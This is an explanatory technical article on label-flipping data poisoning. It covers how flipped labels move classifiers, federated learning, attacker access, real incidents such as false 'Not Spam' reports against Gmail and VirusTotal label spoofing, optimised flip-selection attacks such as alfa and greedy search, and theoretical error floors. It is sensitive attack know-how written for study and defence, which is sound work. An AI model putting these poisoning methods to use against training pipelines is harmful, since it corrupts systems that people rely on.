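# Label-flipping attacks on machine learning and their combination with model-level manipulation

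## What is a label-flipping attack, and who can carry one out?

A label-flipping attack corrupts a machine-learning classifier by changing the labels of some of its training examples but not the examples themselves. For example, suppose people have sorted a collection of emails into spam and legitimate mail. If an attacker relabels some of the spam as legitimate, a filter trained on the collection may let more spam through. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which includes every attack that works only through the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces data poisoning back to 2006, when researchers devised an attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

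In its basic form, label flipping requires no knowledge of the model and almost no computation. The attacker does need access to the labels, which depends on who collects the data and who trains the model.

### How one wrong label moves a model

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, engineers collect training examples, each consisting of an input and a label that names its class. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure has no other standard of correctness, so if a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", training pushes the classifier to answer "dog" for that picture.

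A typical classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into a list of probabilities, p, with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The loss measures how badly p fits the label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. To lower the loss, the training procedure computes its gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. This move is called a gradient step, and a setting called the learning rate controls its size.

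For a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the input's features, the gradient from one example is

(p − t)x

where x is the input written as a list of numbers and t marks the label, with a 1 in the position of the labelled class and a 0 everywhere else. The weights that lead to a given class receive that class's entry of p − t, multiplied by x. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the same difference for the output layer of a deep neural network, where the signals from the layer below take the place of x.

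Suppose there are three classes, the example truly belongs to class 1, and the classifier currently gives p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p − t with the true label (class 1) | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| p − t with the flipped label (class 2) | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.07 |

Because the step runs against the gradient, a negative entry raises a class's score and a positive entry lowers it. The true label therefore raises the score of class 1 slightly and lowers the other two. The flipped label produces a step almost three times as long, towards class 2. If the learning rate times the squared length of x equals 1, the step from the true label raises the probability of class 1 from 0.70 to 0.79. The step from the flipped label cuts it to 0.39 and raises class 2 to 0.50, so the model now predicts class 2. Real learning rates are usually far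 smaller, and the correctly labelled examples counteract a flipped one, but the direction and relative size of the steps still hold.

Relabelling an example from class 1 to class 2 always adds (1, −1, 0) to the gradient, whatever the value of p, as subtracting one row of the table from the other shows. The gradient from the correct label shrinks as the classifier improves. At p = (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), its length is about 0.012, compared with 1.40 for the flipped label, a ratio of more than a hundred. A wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore affects the model much more strongly than a correct one. However, the length of p − t can never exceed √2, or about 1.41, so an attacker who can change only labels can increase the effect only by flipping more of them or choosing better ones to flip.

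If 20 per cent of a group of practically identical inputs carry a flipped label, the opposing gradients cancel when the classifier's predicted probabilities match the label proportions, 0.8 for the true class and 0.2 for the false one. The classifier is less confident but still answers correctly. Its answer changes only when the flipped labels outnumber the true ones. This partly explains why, as NIST notes, label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned samples to ruin a model's performance in general. Large neural networks may not follow this pattern, since they have room to memorise each wrong label separately. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels without a single training error, and then failed on new data.

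### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker picks examples at random and flips their labels. With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues write the flip as changing the label y to 1 − y; with more than two, the new label is drawn at random from the other classes. An attacker can also search for the flips that do the most harm. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) treats this search as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to maximise the error by changing at most L labels.

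An untargeted attack aims to raise the model's error in general, while a targeted attack aims at chosen classes or inputs and tries to leave the rest alone, which also helps it escape notice. Jebreel and colleagues study the standard form of targeted attack, in which the attacker relabels every example of one class in its own data (the source class) as another (the target class). For example, the attacker might relabel fraudulent transactions as legitimate, or handwritten 7s as 1s. A targeted attack can also aim at a single input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who wants to change the decision on one application. In a digit-recognition example from the same paper, relabelling just two training images as "4" made the classifier classify a chosen test image as a 4.

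Sources disagree on whether label flipping is an indiscriminate or a targeted attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies it as indiscriminate and contrasts it with targeted backdoors, in which a model learns to err only when a chosen feature or mark is present. Jebreel and colleagues define it as targeted, and NIST discusses it under both headings. The disagreement seems to be mostly verbal, since flipping can serve either purpose, depending on which labels change and what they change to. The distinction still matters in practice, because a measure of damage that suits an indiscriminate attack can make a targeted one look harmless.

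Accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is the natural measure for an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, researchers also report source-class recall (some papers call it source-class accuracy), which is the share of test inputs from the source class that the model still classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted.

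Suppose an attacker has flipped the labels of 7s to 1s in the training data, and the test set holds 1,000 images of each of the ten digits. Before the attack, the model recognised 950 of the 7s. Afterwards it recognises 600, misclassifies 300 as 1s and misclassifies the other 100 as various other digits. Source-class recall has fallen from 95 to 60 per cent, and the attack success rate is 30 per cent. If nothing else has changed, overall accuracy has dropped by only 3.5 percentage points, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance or a bad batch of data. The success rate should be compared with that of a model trained on unaltered labels, which will also misclassify a few 7s as 1s.

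### Federated learning

In centralised training, one organisation gathers all the examples and can, at least in principle, inspect them. Federated learning deliberately prevents this by leaving the data with the clients, which are the devices or organisations that own them. The clients share only changes to the model.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model, G. Each selected client trains G on its own data for a while, by the gradient steps described above, and arrives at a local model, L_i. It sends back the difference L_i − G, its update. The server then merges the updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the merging rule as

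new G = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

where n is the total number of clients, the sum runs over the m clients selected in that round, and η is the server's own learning rate. Setting η = n/m replaces the global model outright with the average of the local ones. With 100 clients, of whom the server selects 10, that means η = 10, and each update counts for a tenth. With η = 1 each update counts for only a hundredth and the global model moves more slowly. In either case the formula scales down whatever one client sends, and does so without regard to how the client produced it. A common variant weights each client by its number of training examples.

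The clients may be phones or institutions. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-device systems, such as Google's phone keyboard, which have very many clients with little data each, from cross-silo systems, in which a few organisations each hold a lot of data. In both, the data are usually heterogeneous, meaning that clients differ in their mix of classes, kinds of input and number of examples. Hospitals that specialise in different diseases, for example, will have very different labels even if nobody has tampered with them.

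Federated learning helps an attacker because the server never sees the labels. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing any individual one. But each client holds only a small share of the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes federated attackers as both strong and weak because they have complete control over their own part of the system but very little over the system as a whole.

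### Three levels of access

What an attacker can do depends on how far into the training process it can reach, and three levels are worth keeping apart.

In a label-flipping attack, strictly defined, the attacker can change only the class labels of examples, not their features. Xiao and colleagues, Jebreel and colleagues, and Lan, Demetrio and colleagues in *Trust Under Siege* all use this definition. NIST's definition is looser, since it also covers an adversary who generates new examples with wrong labels. Someone who can add examples has more power than someone who can only relabel them, so the strict definition is safer for comparing results.

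An attacker who controls all the local data can also alter inputs or insert invented ones. This makes trigger backdoors possible, in which the attacker stamps a mark on some training images and relabels them so that the model later misclassifies any image bearing the mark. The attacker can also carry out clean-label attacks, which alter the inputs and leave the labels correct. *SAGE* (2026) calls clean-label attacks stealthier than label flipping because each poisoned example still agrees with its label, whereas an inspector can see the mismatch in a flipped example.

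The attacks described so far all count as data poisoning, because the attacker changes only the data and leaves the training program unmodified. In the attack that Jebreel and colleagues describe, the malicious client uses the same model, loss and settings as the honest clients, except that its labels are false.

At the deepest level, the attacker controls the local training software and the update it produces. A client under such control can train for longer than it should, change the learning rate, optimise for a different objective, or edit the weights before sending them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything on the compromised device and can change tactics from round to round, but does not control the server or the honest clients. Changing the training or the update directly is model-level manipulation, which most papers call model poisoning. NIST observes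 that it is most common in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier tampers with a model before delivering it. Someone who can only change labels in a company's central data set cannot do this, because the company computes the gradients itself.

The levels are cumulative, so a client that controls its own training can also flip its labels, train on them, and multiply the resulting update before sending it. This combined attack is not subject to the limit of √2 per example that applies to an attacker who can only flip labels.

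### Who can reach the labels

Spam reporting is the best-documented route. In *The War Against Spam*, the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that Gmail's filter relies heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to learn. Many users rarely or never do so, and many hardly ever check their spam folder for legitimate messages. Honest "Not Spam" labels are therefore scarce, which ought to make false ones more valuable to an attacker. The engineers also mention that spammers create accounts by the thousand. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker with an ordinary account behind the filter can mislabel the mail it receives.

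Spammers have tried label flipping against Gmail. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as not spam, with at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figure for the damage, if any. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, which would force an attacker to recruit or invent more users. NIST dates the Gmail attack to around the time of a 2016 incident and says the attackers sent millions of emails, but doesn't mention false reports. Bursztein's account is closer to the events, and the difference matters here because only the false reports are label flips. Even those are not purely label flips, since the spammers presumably wrote the emails too.

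Malware detection gives attackers several ways to corrupt labels. Xiao and colleagues cite PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDF files, which asked users to validate its decisions and could use their answers to update the classifier. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs submitted files through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines, is a larger target. Researchers and security firms often treat a file as malicious once enough engines flag it, and train their own detectors on the resulting labels. Lan and colleagues exploited this by hiding a small, known piece of malware in an Android app without affecting the app's behaviour. On average, 20 engines then flagged the harmless app. Poisoning 1 per cent of a training set in this way degraded detectors by 15 per cent when the researchers held false alarms to a low rate. By poisoning 0.015 per cent, which would be six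 files in 40,000, they could make a detector flag one particular harmless app as malicious, though for this they also altered the code of the poisoned copies. They call the method label spoofing and distinguish it from label flipping because the attacker alters the file rather than the label, which causes the antivirus engines to mislabel it.

In a similar case outside the laboratory, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer code in March 2013 after someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of it, Reuters reported in August 2015. Microsoft's researchers later found thousands of good files altered in the same way. Two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, told Reuters that it had run such a campaign against its rivals. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this and said that an unknown source had attacked it too, in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking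 the company to the printer case, and nobody has publicly identified the culprits.

Kaspersky Lab's own public experiment of 2010 comes closer to a true label flip, because the files were harmless and only the verdict was false. Reuters reported that the company created ten such files (20, according to Kaspersky Lab's statement) and told VirusTotal that it regarded them as malicious, and that within a week and a half as many as 14 other security companies had declared them dangerous. The other companies seem to have copied the verdict, so the experiment is evidence that wrong labels spread, but it offers little evidence of how they affect a trained classifier.

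Paid labellers have the most direct access. A company that hires crowd workers to sort images or rate comments gives them control over the labels and usually nothing else, which fits the strict definition of the attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* argues that labels from external sources are easy to manipulate because honest errors are already common among them. Xiao and colleagues describe websites that pay workers to run spam campaigns on social networks. Classifiers built to detect those campaigns learn from data taken from the sites, so the sites' administrators can pollute the training data.

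Few attacks have been documented. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and lists three cases: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016; the Gmail campaigns; and a VirusTotal incident. Only the Gmail campaigns involved false labels given to unaltered examples. Tay was not a classifier with labels to flip. In the VirusTotal incident, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone manipulated the inputs by using a code-mutating tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file. The service assigned them to the same family, although some could not run. Organisations still worry about poisoning, and Goldblum and colleagues cite a survey in which they feared it more than any other attack on machine learning. The short list is weak evidence that such attacks do not occur, since companies may seldom notice or publish them.

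None of NIST's three cases comes from federated learning, where the evidence is experimental. However, Jebreel and colleagues argue that label flipping is more feasible in federated than in centralised training, because the server cannot check the labels, and that a non-expert can do it offline before training begins. In some systems, a user might not have to alter any software. For example, a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word takes its labels from what people type, so typing nonsense would supply false labels. Other attackers would use malware or a modified copy of the app. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not verify that a client has trained correctly. An attacker who has modified the app enough to change its labels can often change its model update too.

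## Which labels does an attacker choose to flip?

When one organisation trains a classifier on a central data set, an attacker who can change a fixed number of labels can either pick them at random or search for the flips that do the most harm. Only the search requires skill and knowledge of the classifier. Researchers developed the main search methods between about 2011 and 2018, mostly on classifiers that are small and simple by today's standards.

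### Two chosen flips and two random ones

Suppose an attacker flips two labels in a training set of ten examples, each described by a single number from 1 to 10. Examples 1 to 5 belong to class −1 and examples 6 to 10 to class +1. The learner fits a straight line to the labels by least squares, minimizing the total squared error, and predicts +1 wherever the line is above zero. Before the flips, the line crosses zero at 5.5 and the classifier gets every example right.

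| Labels flipped | Boundary | Examples misclassified, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 5.50 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 7.07 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.17 | 4 |

The last row follows from measuring each position from the centre, as u = x − 5.5. The line's height at the centre is the mean label, m, and its slope is Σuy/82.5, where 82.5 is the sum of u². Flipping the labels at 9 and 10 lowers m from 0 to −0.4 and the slope from 0.30 to 0.11, so the line crosses zero 0.4/0.109 = 3.67 to the right of the centre.

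There are 45 possible pairs. A pair picked at random moves the boundary by 1.04 on average and causes 1.1 errors. In 25 of the 45 pairs the two flips come from different classes, so the mean label stays at zero and the boundary does not move at all. The attacker's best pair avoids this by taking both flips from one class. It also takes them from the far end, where a wrong label flattens the line most. (Flipping 1 and 2 does the same damage in the other direction.)

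The two flips also reinforce each other. Flipping 10 alone moves the boundary by 1.03, and flipping 9 alone moves it by 0.92, but flipping both moves it by 3.67, nearly twice the sum. An attacker therefore cannot score each label separately and flip the ones with the highest scores. This hardly matters with ten examples, because the attacker can try all 45 pairs, but accounting for these interactions becomes the main difficulty with a few hundred.

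### Two nested optimisations

The attacker's problem contains the learner's problem inside it. Write y for the true labels, z for the labels after the attack, and f_z for the classifier that results from training on z. The attacker wants to

maximise R(f_z) over z, with at most L of the labels in z different from those in y,

where R is the error measured against the true labels. Training is itself an optimisation, since f_z is whichever classifier fits the labels z best. Each candidate set of flips thus requires a new round of training before the attacker knows what it achieves.

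Most of the early work attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a two-class classifier that gives each input a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. To train one, the learner minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)).

The first term keeps the weights w small, which favours a wide gap between the classes. The second is the hinge loss, which penalises any example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. The boundary is straight with a linear kernel but can curve with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares inputs by distance.

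An attacker cannot measure the error on future data, so Xiao and colleagues (written around 2014, posted online in 2022) instead use the SVM's training objective, evaluated on the training examples with their original labels. They describe choosing which labels to flip under this objective as an NP-hard subset selection problem. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

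They state that the problem is hard but do not prove it. The reasoning is in an earlier paper by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. The learner minimises a loss that the attacker wants to be large, so the two levels cannot be merged into one ordinary optimisation. Any single flip may change the classifier, and with it the value of every other flip, so the attacker would in principle have to evaluate every combination. Even the simplest nested problems, in which everything is linear, are known to be NP-hard. This does not prove that choosing the flips is NP-hard, because a family of problems can be hard in general while a particular member is easy. The problem is still clearly hard in practice. There are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to search them all on a 12-core workstation but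 stopped the program after a month.

### Approximations

Their alternative, which they call alfa (for "adversarial label flip attack"), replaces the attacker's goal with one that is easier to compute. Let V(a, b) be the loss, on labels b, of a classifier trained on labels a. The attacker looks for labels z that minimise

V(z, z) − V(y, z).

The first term is small when the retrained classifier fits the flipped labels well, and the second is large when the original classifier fits them badly. The attacker therefore favours flips that contradict the original classifier but that a different classifier could fit.

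1. Train an SVM on the true labels, and record the loss that each example has under it with its label kept and with its label flipped.
2. Give each example a number q between 0 and 1 for the degree to which its label flips. With the classifier held fixed, finding the best values of q is a linear program. If every flip costs the same, it comes down to ranking the examples and giving q = 1 to the top L.
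3. Hold q fixed and retrain. Each example now appears twice, with its true label at weight 1 − q and its flipped label at weight q. This is a quadratic program, like ordinary SVM training.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then flip the L labels with the largest q.

The first pass favours flipping the examples that the original classifier gets right most confidently. Later passes replace some of these flips with others that work better together. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that the method usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds on 300 examples. The objective falls at every step, but that does not guarantee the best overall solution. They call the result "near-optimal", but they could not compare it with the true optimum because the exhaustive search never finished.

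Xiao and colleagues later added methods for pursuing the original goal more directly. One, alfa-cr, lets the labels take any value in a range instead of only −1 and +1. It computes how the trained SVM would respond to a small change in each label, moves the labels in the direction that raises the loss on the true labels, and retrains. At regular intervals it turns the labels that have moved furthest into real flips, adding one flip each time until it has used up the budget. The calculation assumes that a small change leaves the same examples on the margin. This holds only for short steps, which is one reason the method retrains so often.

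Another method builds what Xiao and colleagues call correlated clusters, groups of flips that jointly raise the error. It starts with a set of random single flips, tries adding further flips to each, retrains the model to measure the effect, and keeps the groups that do the most harm. This accounts for interactions between flips but requires much more computation. A variant that requires less, alfa-tilt, generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that rotates the SVM's boundary through the largest angle. It tends to flip labels that the original classifier predicts reliably, because those examples are the most likely to pull the boundary towards them once their labels are wrong.

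### What chosen flips achieved

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared alfa with random flips and with two simple rules, which flip the labels of the examples nearest to the boundary or furthest from it. In their first experiment, they generated two-dimensional data with a straight or curved division between the classes and flipped 20 of 100 training labels. The table gives the percentage of 800 test examples that each SVM misclassified.

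| Division and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Curved, linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Curved, RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Random flips raised the error rate by at most about five percentage points, while the same number of deliberately chosen flips raised it by 20 to 36 points. Each result comes from a single example on artificial data, so the exact figures matter little.

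The second experiment used ten real data sets and measured what share of the labels the attacker must flip to raise the error to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing when the classes are equally common. With 200 training examples and an RBF kernel, alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets, between 2.2 and 22.3 per cent of the labels. Random flipping needed roughly two to three and a half times as many. On seismic recordings, for example, alfa needed to flip 7.4 per cent of the labels, compared with 24.0 per cent for random flipping.

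The lowest of these figures exaggerate the threat. On three of the data sets, including the one where 2.2 per cent sufficed, the RBF classifier already misclassified about 35 per cent or more of the test examples before the attack, so the attacker had to cause relatively few additional errors. The share of labels that had to be flipped also rose with the size of the training set. On the seismic data it went from 4.3 per cent with 100 examples to 9.6 per cent with 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert suggest that examples lie far apart in the space that an RBF kernel creates, so each label controls a large region. If so, more data would fill the gaps and each label would control a smaller region.

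Results were less clear with linear kernels. With 200 examples, the simple rule of flipping the labels of the furthest examples needed fewer flips than alfa on four data sets and tied with it on a fifth. On a sixth, of DNA sequences, even random flips did slightly better than alfa. These figures, from Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's own paper, do not support their statement that alfa needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. Flipping the furthest examples, which needs no nested optimisation, gave much of the benefit of choosing which labels to flip.

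Xiao and colleagues tested their wider set of attacks on five real data sets, using 500 training examples from each and tuning the SVM settings by cross-validation, which is a fairer test than using fixed settings. When 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, the four optimised attacks raised the error to nearly 50 per cent, while random flips and the two simple rules barely reached 30 per cent. On artificial data with a curved class boundary, flipping 10 per cent of the labels in correlated clusters raised an RBF classifier's error from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. Flipping the furthest examples again worked well against linear kernels and badly against RBF ones.

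A defence against random label errors does not necessarily work against flips chosen by an attacker. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also attacked an SVM that other researchers had modified to withstand label noise. It withstood random flips, but alfa still damaged it badly. Goldblum and colleagues report the same pattern in the first study of the subject, by Biggio and others in 2011, where chosen flips damaged even learners trained by robust methods.

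### A greedy attack

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a simpler method, in which the attacker has a separate validation set drawn from the same source as the training data. The attack flips one label, retrains the classifier, records the loss on the validation set and restores the label. After doing this for every training example, it makes the flip that produced the highest loss permanent. It then repeats the process with the remaining examples until it has used up the budget.

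With 100 training examples and 20 flips, this means training the classifier 1,810 times, compared with roughly 5 × 10²⁰ times to try every possible set of 20. However, the method never reconsiders a flip, so it can miss two flips that do little harm separately but a lot together. In the ten-example case above, it would still find the best pair, because the flip that does the most harm alone (10, or its mirror image, 1) belongs to that pair.

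Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier, trained with the hinge loss, on three data sets, using 100 training examples and averaging over ten random splits. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the classification error by 2.8 on breast cancer diagnoses, by 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and by 4.5 on spam. They did not test random flips, so their results do not show how much of the damage came from choosing the labels well. They expected such an attack to favour examples far from the decision boundary, where a false label differs from most of the labels around it. Their defence relies on this expectation and relabels examples according to their nearest neighbours.

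### How much error can the learner avoid?

Experiments show how a particular attack affects a particular learner. Theorists have asked how much error even the best possible learner must accept if an adversary corrupts a share η of the data. The answer depends on what the adversary may change and, to a surprising degree, on whether it may choose which examples to corrupt.

Random label noise does not put a lower limit on the error a learner can reach, as long as the noise rate η is below one half. If every label flips independently with probability 0.3, the true label is still the more common one for each kind of input, and enough data will reveal it. Computer scientists have known since the late 1980s that efficient algorithms can exploit this for some classes of functions, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many such algorithms can reach arbitrarily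 high accuracy at any noise rate bounded away from one half.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gave the first lower bound on error under adversarial noise. In its model, an adversary controls each example with probability η and may replace both the input and the label. Kearns and Li show that the learner cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). The proof takes two possible labelling rules that disagree only on rare inputs, with total probability ε. Genuine examples of those inputs arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε, and the adversary supplies the same inputs with the opposite labels at a rate of η. When the two rates are equal, which happens at ε = η/(1 − η), the data look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess between them. As Kearns and Li put it informally, 90 per cent accuracy requires less than about 10 per cent error in the data.

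Xiao and colleagues cite this figure as the lower bound for "stochastic" label noise, which is misleading because the bound applies to an adversary who can forge whole examples. Random label noise has no such bound.

An adversary who sees all the data before choosing which examples to corrupt is more dangerous than one who cannot. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced this model and proved that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η, where η is the share of examples the adversary may corrupt. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, restates the argument, in which the adversary needs to change only labels. Suppose one input makes up 20 per cent of the data and the adversary may flip 10 per cent of all labels. It flips half the labels on that input. The learner now sees the input labelled +1 and −1 equally often and has no evidence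 for either. If it guesses wrongly, it errs on 20 per cent of future inputs, twice the share of labels flipped.

Blanc shows that the factor of two disappears if the classifier can randomise its answers. On the 20 per cent of inputs whose labels are evenly split, it can guess at random and be wrong half the time, which gives an overall error of 10 per cent. Blanc proves that, with enough data, a learner that randomises can bring its error arbitrarily close to η against any adversary that changes only labels, and gives an algorithm that does so. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can do about as well if no single input is common, so the floor of 2η depends on some inputs being repeated often.

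| What the adversary controls | Floor with fixed answers | Floor with random answers | Both floors at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; labels flip at random | None | None | 0%, 0% |
| Whole examples, at random places | η/(1 − η) | ½η/(1 − η) | 11.1%, 5.6% |
| Labels only, at places it chooses | 2η | η | 20%, 10% |
| Whole examples, at places it chooses | 2η | 1.5η | 20%, 15% |

The second and third rows matter most here. In the worst case, an adversary who can only flip labels but chooses which ones does more damage than one who can forge entire examples but only at randomly selected positions. If the classifier is deterministic, the adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do no more worst-case damage by also forging inputs.

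All these floors describe the worst case over possible true labellings and input distributions. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels in a given data set may cause less than a 20 per cent error, because the remaining labels may make the correct answer obvious. The floors also assume that some function available to the learner fits the true labels perfectly.

Given enough data, a learner that picks the function with the fewest mistakes on the training data has an error of about 2η when a fraction η of the labels is flipped, so flipping 10 per cent of them should leave it with an error of no more than about 20 per cent. This guarantee does not limit what an attack can do to an ordinary classifier. On half of the ten real data sets, alfa brought an SVM with an RBF kernel, trained on 200 examples, to 50 per cent error by flipping fewer than 10 per cent of the labels. The guarantee does not apply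 here because the classes in the real data cannot be separated perfectly, 200 examples are few for so flexible a classifier, and an SVM adds up hinge losses instead of counting mistakes, so one example far on the wrong side of the boundary can outweigh several near it.

### What the attacker has to know

The ten-example case shows how much the best choice depends on the learner. Suppose the learner picks the boundary with the fewest mistakes instead of fitting a line. Flipping 9 and 10 then has no effect, because a boundary at 5.5 still gets eight of the ten labels right and no other position does better. Against this learner, the attacker should flip 7 and 8. The boundary then moves to between 8 and 9, where it gets only example 6 wrong on the flipped labels. By the original labels, the classifier gets three examples wrong. An attacker who does not know which learner is in use could waste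 both flips.

Random flipping requires only access to the labels. Flipping the examples nearest to or furthest from the decision boundary also requires a classifier trained on similar data, to locate the boundary. The alfa family requires the full training set, the true labels, the learning algorithm and its settings. Xiao and colleagues left attackers with partial knowledge to future work. Paudice and colleagues assume the attacker has all of this and a validation set. They concede that such an attacker is unrealistic but defend the assumption as a way to find the worst case. In practice, few people who can change labels know this much. A crowd worker, for instance, sees only the examples that the employer sends and may never learn what classifier the employer will train.

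An attacker with only partial knowledge may still succeed against simple models. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Zhao and others that chose flips by gradient ascent and worked against several kinds of linear classifier without access to their internals. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for one particular input may need very few flips. In the 2025 study of linear classifiers, relabelling two digits was enough.

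Choosing which labels to flip is harder for deep neural networks than for SVMs. SVM training has a single best value of its objective, and an attacker can calculate the effects of small label changes. A deep network can settle on many different sets of weights, depending on its random starting point and the order of the examples, so even an attacker who knows everything about the data can't be certain what a flip will do. Measuring the effect by retraining takes a lot of computation. The greedy attack would need about 25 million training runs to choose 500 labels out of 50,000. Influence functions could reduce that computation by estimating the effect of an example without retraining, but the estimates are approximate.

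With more than two classes, the attacker must also decide what each label should become. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the best replacement is not clear in this case. Neither the alfa experiments nor those of Paudice and colleagues tested a deep network, so the large advantage of chosen flips over random ones is established mainly for small, simple classifiers. In federated learning, the server sends the current model to every selected client, so the attacker knows more about the model and can recompute its flips in every round.

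## How much damage do flipped labels do in federated learning?

In federated learning experiments, the damage from flipped labels has ranged from no measurable harm to a model that can no longer recognise a whole class. The damage depends mostly on how much of the attacked class's data the malicious clients hold, and on how many of those clients the server selects, especially in the last few rounds. Malicious clients usually relabel every example of one class, or all of their data, and few experiments search for the most damaging examples to flip.

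### Rules for relabelling

The standard targeted attack relabels one source class as one target class. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), for example, 20 per cent of the clients change class 1 labels to class 0.

In a fixed permutation, all the malicious clients use the same list to change every class. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the list might turn each class c into 9 − c, so 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6. Random relabelling draws each new label at random from the other classes. The 2026 paper uses it to imitate low-quality clients rather than hostile ones, replacing 50 or 80 per cent of the labels at 30 per cent of the clients.

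An attacker can also run its examples through the current global model, which it receives from the server, and give each one the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This slightly increases the effect of each flip. In the earlier example with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), relabelling to class 3 instead of class 2 lengthens p − t from 1.07 to 1.16, and the difference almost disappears when the model is confident. The rule may help more by coordinating the malicious clients. They all receive the same model, so they will tend to pick the same false label for similar inputs without communicating.

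An attack needs fewer flips if the attackers coordinate. If they all use the same false label, that label only has to outnumber the true one among similar inputs. If they relabel at random among nine other classes, each false label gets a ninth of the flips, and the true label remains the most common until more than 90 per cent of the examples are wrong. Random relabelling is a weak attack by this measure, although it still makes the model less confident.

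### Dilution by averaging

Suppose that local training on a malicious client always produces the same corrupted model, which makes the error the attacker wants, and that local training on an honest client always produces the same honest model, which does not. If k of the m selected clients are malicious, a plain mean puts the new global model k/m of the way from the honest model to the corrupted one. One attacker among ten selected clients therefore leaves the global model a tenth of the way along, no matter how many labels it flips or how many rounds it joins. The global model's predictions change only if it crosses some point on the line between the two models, perhaps near the middle.

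Real clients usually train too briefly for this. At the opposite extreme, each client takes a single gradient step. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the average of their steps equals one step on all their data combined. The damage then depends on the share of the class's examples that carry the false label. This share equals the malicious share of the clients if all clients hold equal amounts of similar data, but the two can differ greatly when the data are heterogeneous.

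Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested whether one of ten clients could use false labels to make a clothing classifier mistake a chosen picture of a sandal for a sneaker. They added up to 1,000 copies of the picture, labelled "sneaker", to that client's data. This had no effect on the global model, even though adding examples goes beyond strict label flipping. They note that about 50 such examples can be enough in centralised training.

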